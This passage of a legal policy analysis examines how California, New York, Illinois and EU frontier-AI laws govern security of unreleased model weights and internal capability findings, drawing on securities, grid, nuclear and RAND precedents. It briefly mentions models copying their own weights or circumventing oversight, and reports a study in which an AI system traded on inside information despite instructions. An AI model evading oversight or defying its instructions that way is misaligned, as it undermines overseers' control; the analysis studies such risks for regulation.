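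The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could describe models that nobody outside the company can use, or weights that the company has not published. Most commercial models are unreleased only in the second sense, because customers can use them online while the weights stay secret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause as covering safeguards that protect "model weights from unauthorized access or modification", which is broader on both points. But a court would start from the statute's words, and a new law should specify which weights it covers.

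An AI system might also copy weights without human help. It is doubtful that a model counts as an internal "party", but another of the ten topics covers most of this risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A single sentence promising industry-standard controls might satisfy California's law but would be harder to defend under New York's. New York's law also lets the supervising office make rules to implement it and consider requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The office could use its rulemaking power to explain what counts as detail.

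### What they require for capability findings

The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests for thresholds of dangerous capability, and how it reviews its assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. These provisions are about catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

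An unpublished benchmark score normally falls outside that definition, even if it would be valuable to a competitor or a gambler. A report that a model took an unauthorized action also falls outside it, unless the company treats the report as evidence of catastrophic risk or it meets the narrow definition of a reportable incident.

When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore let outside testers examine a model for months before it has to publish these summaries.

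The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that schedule and informs the state, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement. The word "any" may matter more than the interval, because a developer that carries out one brief assessment a year has only that one to summarise. The developer's framework must describe its approach to these assessments, but the laws do not specify how many it must carry out or how thorough they must be.

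The three laws protect the summaries from public disclosure. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records act does not apply to them. New York's law appears to contain a drafting error. Its public records exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, which covers frameworks, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The intention is clear enough, but a company worried about secrecy would want the legislature to correct the error.

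None of the three laws requires a procedure for handling findings inside the company. A framework could cover every topic on the list without requiring the testers in the copied-checkpoint case to tell the security staff about their findings. The closest provision requires the developer to describe governance practices that ensure it carries out the framework, which helps only if the framework already includes a rule on who must be told about a result. State law also gives certain employees protected ways to report serious dangers, but companies still decide how results are routinely shared.

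Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure, not just describe, an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for such models. The duty is general enough to include protection against theft by insiders.

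How far the act covers models in internal use is less certain. As Kwon and Casper explain, it applies to general-purpose models placed "on the market", but it also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". One of the act's explanatory recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Because internal use normally involves connecting the model to tools and company data, Kwon and Casper conclude that most models a developer uses internally for real work would be covered. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, and in their view it does not extend to using AI to speed up commercial development.

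The Code of Practice supports this reading because it requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development. It also lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could use this freedom to classify its internal environment as low-risk and protect it less.

The Code is stricter than the state laws about capability findings. Signatories must produce a Model Report with detailed evaluation results, not just a summary. Kwon and Casper say that this duty, too, depends on placing the model on the market, so for purely internal models the regulator would mostly receive a "high-level description" of the company's processes. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed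 report should be due as well. Until a regulator or court settles this, a cautious developer should assume it may owe the full report.

### A weak framework, truthfully described and followed

The difference between describing an approach and having adequate protection shows most clearly with a framework that is bad on purpose. Suppose a large developer publishes the following policy:

- The company keeps unreleased weights on its own servers, and any of its 900 researchers may copy them to another machine without approval.
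- It keeps no log of copies. Once a year it emails staff a reminder not to take weights home.
- It has no defence against a determined insider, because it considers the cost too high.
- Test results stay with the team that produced them unless the team leader decides to share them.

We assume that the policy also covers the other topics on the statutory list, that everything in it is true, and that staff follow it exactly.

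**California.** The developer has written, published and implemented a framework, complies with it, and has made no false statement. The state's best argument would rest on the definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document that promised nothing might fail that definition, but this one promises a yearly email, and the statute does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill to require developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk, which suggests that even an admission of doing very little could comply. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty.

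The weak framework therefore probably passes, and under it the engineer's Friday-evening copy would break no rule.

In New York, the developer would have to give more detail. It might need to identify which staff can copy the weights, what machines they may use and how the company would notice a theft. The state could also argue that a company with no defence against insiders does not "handle" transfers by internal parties. That argument is stronger than any available in California, but it is still uncertain, because handling a risk badly may still count as handling it. If the supervising office used its rulemaking power to impose a minimum level of security, the developer could reply that the law authorises rules about disclosure and does not address how strong security must be. The extra detail would probably make weak security easier to see without making it unlawful.

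**Illinois.** From 2028, the law's wording has the same effect as California's, except that an independent auditor would read the unredacted framework and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor might well find those controls poor. But the audit is mainly about whether the developer has complied with the law, and a developer can comply by faithfully following a weak framework.

**European Union.** The truthful description does not help the developer under the EU act. If any researcher can copy the weights without leaving a record, it is very hard to call the protection adequate, and the published policy would be evidence against the company. The outcome still depends on whether the model falls within the act and whether a regulator is willing to find the protection inadequate. A less extreme case would be much harder to decide. For example, reasonable experts could disagree about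 whether a company needs two approvals for every copy or only for copies of its most capable model.

Publication puts pressure on developers to avoid weak frameworks, because customers and journalists would notice a policy like this one, but the redaction clauses reduce that pressure. A developer may remove text where necessary to protect its cybersecurity, and an accurate description of its controls would help a thief more if the controls are weak. The company in the example could plausibly redact the first three points. The public would then learn only that the company had withheld its rules on weight access for security reasons, and a company with excellent controls might publish the same notice.

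### What California removed from its bill

SB 53 has no minimum standard partly because Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that had one, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity safeguards before training began, reasonable measures to prevent critical harm and a way to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

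Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 drew on their recommendations and concentrated on transparency. The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists what its sponsors had since given up to meet opponents' concerns. The following changes affect weights and findings most:

- **Internal-use assessments.** Developers would no longer have to make their risk assessments of models in internal use public. They would send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential.
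- **Audits.** The bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- **Coverage.** The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.
- **Incidents.** Some events became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

The change to internal-use assessments reduced the public's information about capability findings more than any other change. The committee observed that the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, and that transparency reports describe only released models. Under the final bill, outside researchers cannot compare what a developer tells the state about its strongest internal model with what it says publicly about the version it sells.

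Even after the amendment, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed quarterly reporting as unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. That danger justifies keeping the details secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the whole assessment, because the bill already allowed developers to redact documents they had to publish. The legislature could have required a redacted version for the public and a fuller one for the state.

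Anthropic supported the amended bill. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047, and said the bill would make practices many developers already followed legally binding. That is a fair description of what the law adds, since a developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

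This history could also influence a judge asked to read a minimum level of weight security into SB 53, because the previous bill contained substantive standards, the governor vetoed it, and the legislature then chose disclosure. A state that wants a minimum standard will need to write it explicitly into law.

### Gaps in the coverage of internal use

In a January 2026 study, Kwon and Casper examined how regulation would apply to a model that never leaves its developer. They compared the European rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps.

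California and New York require a framework to cover the review that precedes "extensive" internal use, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it or how much the company depends on the results. The federal bill has a larger gap. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that has not complied. Such a ban would have little effect on a company that never releases the model.

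A second gap arises because internal models change continuously. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the developer doesn't have to make a new disclosure if its own criteria treat each change as minor. By the time the quarterly summary arrives, the model may have changed again. The European Code ties reassessment to events such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to run on, but the developer still decides whether those events have "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

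The remaining gap is that regulators can't ask about a system unless they know it exists. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but only from companies the department knows to ask. New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not the models they run internally. Kwon and Casper also found no independent way to check the summaries that companies send to California and New York.

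The study analyzes legal texts and does not show that any developer has used these gaps to avoid a duty. Some of its concerns matter less for the companies considered here. Few firms both train models at this scale and earn over $500 million a year, so regulators can probably name nearly all of them without a register. The study also predates the Illinois law, which will let auditors read unredacted material starting in 2028. Its finding about hidden models remains persuasive, because even a regulator who knows a company well may not know what it trained last month.

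Kwon and Casper suggest defining internal deployment by what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. An alternative is a threshold for the total computing power spent running a model, which is easier to verify but only loosely related to risk. A procedure for weights can avoid most of the difficulty of defining internal deployment. The weights can be stolen as soon as the developer saves the first useful checkpoint, so the duty can begin then, whatever the company later does with the model. For capability findings, the duty can begin when someone records a result. Neither rule would need a definition of "extensive" use.

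## Choosing the form of the duty

A legislature that wants a minimum standard for weight security has to choose what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) classifies rules by which stage of a company's work they regulate. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, specifies the measures a company must take. A performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule regulates the planning stage, requiring the company to analyse its own risks, write procedures to control them and, usually, follow those procedures.

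The written-procedure duty is a management-based rule. The three state laws on frontier AI are also management-based in a weaker sense, because Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure requirement as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it aims to make managers more concerned about the harm their company might cause.

### One clause in three forms

These invented clauses regulate access to weights in each of the three forms:

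- Prescriptive: "A large frontier developer shall allow a person to copy the weights of an unreleased model only after two other authorised employees have approved the copy, and shall keep a record of every copy for five years."
- Performance-based: "A large frontier developer shall protect the weights of its unreleased models so that no insider acting alone can move them to an unapproved machine without the developer detecting the transfer within one hour."
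- Management-based: "A large frontier developer shall establish, maintain, follow and enforce written procedures reasonably designed, in view of its operations and of what its unreleased models can do, to prevent unauthorised access to their weights. The procedures shall identify who and what can reach the weights, how each could misuse that access, and which controls and tests address the danger."

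If an engineer copies a checkpoint to an unapproved server, her employer's legal position depends on which clause applies. Under the prescriptive clause, the company is in breach as soon as she copies the file without two approvals, and an inspector can prove it from the log alone. But the company would have complied if two colleagues had approved the copy without thinking.

Under the performance-based clause, the company has complied if an alarm reported the transfer within an hour. If the company learned of the copy only when an employee found it later, it has broken the rule, however thorough its paperwork.

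The management-based clause leads to a longer inquiry. An inspector would ask whether the procedures covered the possibility that the approved machines might fill up, whether the company had tested its alarms, and what it had done about earlier shortcuts. It is the inquiry most likely to find the cause of the lapse, but also the most open to argument.

### What each form needs in order to work

A performance-based rule needs a result that the government can measure at reasonable cost, such as the pollution leaving a factory. Theft of weights is a poor candidate because it can go unnoticed, so a company with a clean record may have been lucky. A regulator can measure a substitute, for example by hiring specialists to attempt a theft, and the performance-based clause above relies on such tests. But a test covers only the methods the specialists try in the time they have.

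Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms work alike and whose technology is stable, because the government can identify a good measure once and apply it everywhere. The large AI developers are few and do broadly similar work, but their technology changes quickly. For example, a rule that listed which employees may open a weight file might not cover an AI agent running experiments under an employee's account. But some controls, such as requiring a second approval, logging copies and promptly removing access when somebody leaves, would have made sense five years ago and will probably still make sense in five years.

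Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where the government can neither measure the result nor find one precaution that suits every firm. In such cases, the companies know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and the rule makes them use that knowledge. Weight security mostly fits this description. However, a regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also be unable to recognise a good plan, and Coglianese and Lazer accept that this makes enforcement harder.

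Capability findings are less suited to a measurable standard. A regulator can measure how many hours pass between a dangerous test result and the head of security learning of it, so a fixed deadline could work if the company records its results. But there is no comparable measure of whether the company ran the right tests.

A law can combine these forms of duty. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires meat and poultry plants to write and follow their own plans for controlling contamination, and also limits the E. coli and Salmonella its laboratories may find. The tests would not be enough on their own, because they cover only a limited number of samples and the meat sometimes ships before the results come back. A rule on weights could similarly treat attempted thefts as a supplementary test.

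The drafter must also decide how detailed the planning requirements should be. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal Environmental Protection Agency lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial start-up to equipment inspections. Vague wording makes enforcement arbitrary and lets friendly inspectors interpret it in a company's favour. Very specific wording gives up the flexibility that justified a management-based rule. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and put the detail in guidance that companies may depart from. This approach would suit AI because an agency can revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

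### Requiring a plan, its execution, or both

Coglianese and Lazer also use a simple model to work out what the law should require of companies. In the first stage, a company decides whether to study its risks and write a plan, at a cost of C. In the second, it decides whether to carry out the plan, which brings it a gain or loss of M. The company learns M only by planning, and before that it has an estimate, E(M). The law sets two expected penalties, P₁ for having no plan and P₂ for having a plan and not following it.

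Without penalties, the company writes a plan if E(M) is greater than C, and follows it if M is greater than zero. With penalties, it follows the plan if M is greater than −P₂, meaning that following it costs less than the penalty. It writes the plan if E(M) − C is greater than −P₁. That gives four cases:

| | Following the plan benefits the company (M > 0) | Following the plan costs the company (M < 0) |
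|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > C) | No mandate needed | Require the company to follow its plan |
| Planning does not look worthwhile (E(M) < C) | Require a plan | Require both |

In the top-right case, a rule that only punishes companies for not following their plans can discourage them from making any. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan.

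If finding a dangerous capability obliges a developer to delay a launch or buy expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to skip the test or describe the result vaguely. A law that attaches consequences to capability findings should therefore also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and record the results.

Developers already have commercial reasons to plan how to protect their weights, but they may not carry out controls that slow down researchers and mainly protect outsiders unless the law requires it. Coglianese and Lazer believe that most problems call for mandating both planning and implementation, and this appears to be true of both parts of the proposed duty.

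### The duty in securities law

The closest American precedent comes from the rules against insider trading. Staff at banks and investment firms often need confidential information for their work, and some could profit by trading on it. In the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988, Congress required the firms to have procedures against this. The requirement is in Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act for brokers and dealers, and in Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act for investment advisers. Section 15(g) appears in older cases as Section 15(f) because Congress relettered the subsections in 2010, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

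The wording of Section 204A, in the U.S. Code's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information*, is a useful model because almost every word in it does some work:

- "Establish" means that the firm must have the procedures before anything goes wrong, and "written" means that an unwritten custom will not do.
- "Maintain" requires the firm to keep them current as its business changes.
- "Enforce" requires it to check whether staff obey them and to act when they do not.
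- "Reasonably designed" sets the standard that the procedures must meet.
- "Taking into consideration the nature of" the adviser's business means that a firm cannot simply copy another firm's manual.
- "Misuse" refers to conduct that the securities laws already prohibit.
- "Material, nonpublic information" is information that has not become widely available and that a reasonable investor would consider important.

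A drafter of an AI law would most want to borrow the phrase "reasonably designed". According to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, the test is whether a firm designed, implemented, tested and enforced controls appropriate for its business and technology. It does not require perfection or make a firm liable for every failure. Under the federal guidelines for sentencing companies, a failure to prevent an offence likewise does not by itself prove that a compliance programme was ineffective.

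Common practice in the industry also helps determine what is reasonable. This could seriously weaken a duty on AI developers, since a company might defend poor controls by showing that its competitors' were no better. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. An AI statute could likewise state that common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but not a complete defence.

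Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 206(4)-7 requires an investment adviser to have written policies against violations of the Investment Advisers Act as a whole. At least once a year, the adviser must review whether the policies are adequate and effectively implemented. It must also appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Because the review covers adequacy as well as implementation, a firm that follows a bad policy should discover the problem itself. The compliance officer gives the regulator a named person to question.

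Congress also told the SEC to require specific procedures where it considers them necessary. The SEC used this power in 2004 to make advisers adopt codes of ethics, under which certain employees report their personal trades. The securities duty is therefore a management-based rule that the regulator can supplement with specific requirements, and an AI law could copy that structure.

### Penalties for weak procedures

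The SEC can act against weak procedures without alleging that anyone traded illegally. According to the SEC's *Private Equity Firm Ares Management LLC Charged With Compliance Failures* (2020), Ares invested several hundred million dollars in a public company in 2016 and gained the right to appoint a senior Ares employee to the company's board. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that this director also belonged to the Ares team involved in trading the company's securities, and that Ares's policies did not address the risks of this dual role. The reason may have been that Ares rarely held seats on the boards of listed companies.

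The law firm Seward & Kissel says Ares followed many of its written policies. But those policies gave compliance staff too much discretion and let investment staff judge whether information was material. Ares also did not always properly document why it had approved a trade. The SEC's order, quoted in NYU's database of SEC actions, faulted Ares for failing to "implement and enforce" some of its written policies. Ares paid $1 million, although the SEC found no evidence of misuse, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines Ares Management for Inadequate MNPI Policies and Procedures*.

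Marathon Asset Management settled a similar case for $1.5 million in September 2024, described in Juteau and Kamaraju's *Will Recent Innovations in SEC Insider Trading and MNPI Enforcement Endure?* Marathon invested in the debt of troubled companies and often joined other creditors in negotiating with them. For one such negotiation it hired a consultant, who signed a confidentiality agreement and could then receive the company's secrets. Marathon spoke to him regularly but did not sign its own agreement or restrict its trading until the following month. The SEC objected that Marathon had no procedure for reviewing how consultants handled confidential information and did not ask them to vouch for their own policies. It did not allege that Marathon improperly received or used any secret.

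An AI developer that hires outside testers for an unreleased model is in a similar position. The testers know what the model can do before the public does. A regulator applying the Marathon approach would ask how the developer checks what the testers do with that knowledge.

In a third case, from December 2023, the investment adviser OEP Capital Advisors had a policy requiring staff to keep inside information confidential except where disclosure was "necessary for legitimate business purposes". The SEC objected that OEP had no procedure for deciding when disclosure was necessary. Many drafters would write the same exception into a policy on capability findings without noticing that such a procedure was missing.

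These cases give the duty much of its practical force, but they have limits as authority. All three firms settled, so no court decided whether the SEC had read the law correctly. Juteau and Kamaraju regard the Marathon and OEP cases as novel expansions that a new administration might not continue. But the Ares case dates from May 2020, which suggests that the approach is older, and Michael and colleagues doubt that the SEC has lost interest in such cases. A fairer criticism is that the SEC judges policies in hindsight. Once somebody has pointed out the risk of a director also being on a trading team, it seems obvious that the policy should have covered it.

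### Prescriptive precedents and a Senate bill

Cybersecurity rules for the North American power grid are much more specific. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, drafts them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and makes them binding. For their more important control systems, companies must check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation on record. They must also remove a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours of the dismissal. An inspector can verify both from dates in a log, without deciding what is reasonable.

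The disadvantage is that such rules are slow to change. The commission approved a major revision, version 5, in November 2013, and companies did not have to comply until July 2016. Leading AI developers can replace their best models several times in that time. The delay matters little for a rule on removing access for people who leave, but it would be a serious problem for a rule on how to monitor AI agents. The grid standards also require companies to document how they will meet each requirement, so even this precedent combines prescriptive rules with written procedures.

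The Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects "safeguards information", which is unclassified but sensitive material about how nuclear facilities defend themselves against theft and sabotage. Facilities must establish a system for protecting this information, and the rules specify much of what the system must include. A person generally needs a work-related reason to see the information and must pass a background check that includes fingerprinting. Staff must lock up any documents they leave unattended.

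The nuclear rules are the better precedent for capability findings because they protect knowledge that people can carry in their heads. They also make allowances for some outsiders who will need the information, for example by exempting state governors from the fingerprinting requirement. But they apply to a fairly stable category of facts, such as the layout of alarms. A new model can have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list, so a rule for capability findings has to require the developer to decide which results are sensitive and explain how it decides.

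The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) proposed a federal standard for AI itself. Senator Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency and others, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards to protect model weights "and other sensitive information". Developers would have had to implement the standards and report on how they did so, and a new office in the Department of Commerce could have set up ways to verify the reports.

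The bill made the standards binding but left their form to the agencies, which could have listed required controls, set a level of protection, or told developers to write their own plans. Leaving this choice to the agencies made some sense because they knew more about attackers than Congress did. But the bill set no deadline for the cybersecurity standards, although it gave officials one year to issue several other rules. It also did not mention how developers should handle test results internally, though the phrase "other sensitive information" may cover them.

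The bill's definitions also left unclear whether it covered unreleased models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if they were "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could have argued that a model still in training, or one that only its own researchers could use, did not meet that condition. However, the bill's definition of a developer included a company that had taken steps to begin training, which weakens that argument.

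### Whether mandated planning changes results

The most detailed early evidence on management-based rules comes from food safety, and it is mixed. From the late 1990s, American regulators required meat, poultry and fish processors to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits for each, monitor them and correct failures. The USDA later reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, just under 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. Three years after the rule took effect for fish, most fish processors still had noncompliant plans.

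The regulators also struggled to judge the plans. USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant but could assess only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. In the fish industry, the Food and Drug Administration could inspect a plant once a year. On about half of the visits, the production line the inspectors had chosen was not running, so they looked only at the paperwork.

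Even so, the USDA found that Salmonella in meat fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and major bacterial illnesses from food fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures compare the country before and after the rule, with no control group of exempt plants. The USDA also combined its planning rule with limits on bacteria, so the figures do not show how much the planning contributed.

Some results for the chemical industry are weaker than they look. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But federal regulators did not adopt the planning rule that protects workers until 1992, or the one that protects the public until 1996, so part of the fall probably came before either rule.

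Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals requires companies to write a plan but not to follow it. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that companies' use of the toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and that releases fell by 87%. However, many other New England states without such a law also had better-than-average reductions in releases.

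In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared changes in toxic chemical releases at factories in the 14 states that had adopted planning requirements with changes at factories in states that had not. Releases fell more where the law required planning. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because national trends should affect both groups, but the states that adopted such laws may also have differed in other ways.

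*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reached a similar conclusion about a broader set of pollution-prevention programmes, many of them voluntary. It used differences in the timing and content of states' programmes, and found strong evidence that the programmes can affect releases from individual facilities. Its working-paper version cautions that the data are reported by the polluters, so a change in how closely regulators monitor them can alter what they report as well as what they release.

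Mandatory planning often seems to help, though it is hard to predict by how much. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think such strategies deserve more use but doubt that their results are large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

The effect on AI developers could well be smaller. A factory that studies its use of chemicals may find a way to save money, and will then carry out its plan voluntarily. A developer that studies who can access its weights is more likely to find changes that would make extra work for its researchers. The factory's neighbours can also see annual figures for its chemical releases, but nobody publishes how many people could have stolen a model.

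Krawiec makes a more fundamental criticism of internal procedures in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. American law often reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. She argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of such a programme, and that courts and regulators have trouble detecting the imitation, especially after the event. The company then gets legal protection and a good reputation without changing its conduct. She found little evidence that internal compliance programmes deter misconduct and growing evidence that they do not.

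Even a company that already behaves responsibly may have to pay for an elaborate compliance programme just to protect itself, because every large organisation will have some violations and courts treat organisations without a programme harshly.

Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations, and she does not argue that all cooperative regulation must fail. She mainly criticises laws that reward a company for having a compliance programme, often by giving it a defence after misconduct. The proposed duty would instead penalise a company for having poor procedures. This would remove the reward for adopting procedures just for show, but they would still be hard to detect. If an inspector can't tell a working procedure from one that exists only on paper, the penalties will fall mainly on companies whose procedures are badly written.

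The best way for a drafter to guard against cosmetic compliance is to require evidence that is hard to fake, such as automatically generated access logs, the results of staged theft attempts, or records showing that the company revoked someone's access after a breach. The law can specify these records and tests even if it lets the company choose its own controls.

### How far the securities analogy extends

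The two industries have much in common. In both, many employees need access to sensitive material to do their jobs, so a simple ban would not work. Each firm knows better than the government how that material moves through its offices and computers. It also makes sense in both industries to act before anyone is harmed, and the SEC's cases show that this is practicable.

The analogy is weakest on the definition of misuse. Section 204A requires firms to prevent conduct that other laws define and prohibit, so an adviser cannot make insider trading lawful by permitting it in a manual. No equivalent body of law states which employees may use model weights or for what. If a statute only required procedures against "unauthorised access", a company could comply by authorising nearly everyone, like the developer in the earlier example that let 900 researchers copy its weights. The statute therefore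 needs its own definition, which could, for instance, treat access as unauthorised unless the person needs it for a specific task and a colleague has approved it.

AI developers also lack the experience of financial firms, which have had decades to learn what the SEC expects of them. Michael and colleagues observe that even in finance, no accepted standards yet exist for giving AI tools access to confidential information. They also mention a 2023 British study in which an AI system reportedly traded on inside information despite instructions not to. A developer's procedures would have to restrict what its models can technically access, because a written instruction may not be enough. With so little settled practice, the meaning of "reasonably designed" will be uncertain for some years unless a regulator issues guidance.

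Misuse is also harder to discover and undo than illegal trading. Illegal trades leave records on an exchange, which can prompt an investigation, and a court can order the trader to give up the profits. A stolen checkpoint may leave a record only in the developer's own systems, and nobody can take back every copy. This is an argument for requiring logs and alarms from the start rather than waiting for enforcement cases to establish that a reasonable company would have had them.

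Finally, the securities duty exists to stop firms from misusing information, so it offers little guidance on when they must pass it on. For weights, the formula needs only the clearer definition of misuse, a few fixed controls and a power for the regulator to add more, but for findings the drafter must add a separate duty to pass on dangerous results.

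## Writing the procedure for access to model weights

Whoever writes a procedure for protecting weights must first decide whom it should keep out. Rules that stop a hurried employee may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, and defences against one can slow ordinary research.

### Security levels and the attackers they assume

The most widely used scale comes from RAND's 2024 study of weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five groups by skill, resources and existing access. Each group can do everything the weaker groups can, and each corresponds to one of five security levels (SL1 to SL5).

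| Level | Attacker the company should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with little money |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, and the most capable state more than 80%, assuming a single attempt against an average technology company. Most of the experts considered insiders a serious risk. They agreed much more about what the three weaker groups can do than about what states can do, so a legal minimum at SL3 would have firmer expert support than one at SL4 or SL5.

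RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months.

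That is an estimate of what companies could do, and they may take much longer. In 2024 RAND listed seven priority measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, and judged all seven feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, press reports still placed two leading developers at or just below SL3.

Protection against attacks by states begins at the levels above SL3, which require changes to buildings and hardware as well as to access rules. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls and focuses on facilities, hardware and staffing, because companies must plan for them years in advance. Its target date for reaching SL5 is 2028 or 2029.

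RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites for running trained models, with devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND believes companies could build them now with proven technology. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not suit a laboratory that retrains its models every day.

A legislature should be cautious about writing RAND's "SL3" or the NIST catalogue directly into a statute. RAND warned in 2024 that its benchmarks were guidelines and not part of a compliance regime. NIST's controls also contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* for companies that sell cloud services to the federal government, requires authorising access for "organization-defined individuals and roles". A company could name its entire research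 staff. A better rule would make the developer choose a security level for each model, list the controls it relies on and justify any it leaves out.

### What developers claim

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. These accounts do not name the assessors or describe their tests, so outsiders cannot check the rating.

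Anthropic claims a security level below SL3. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

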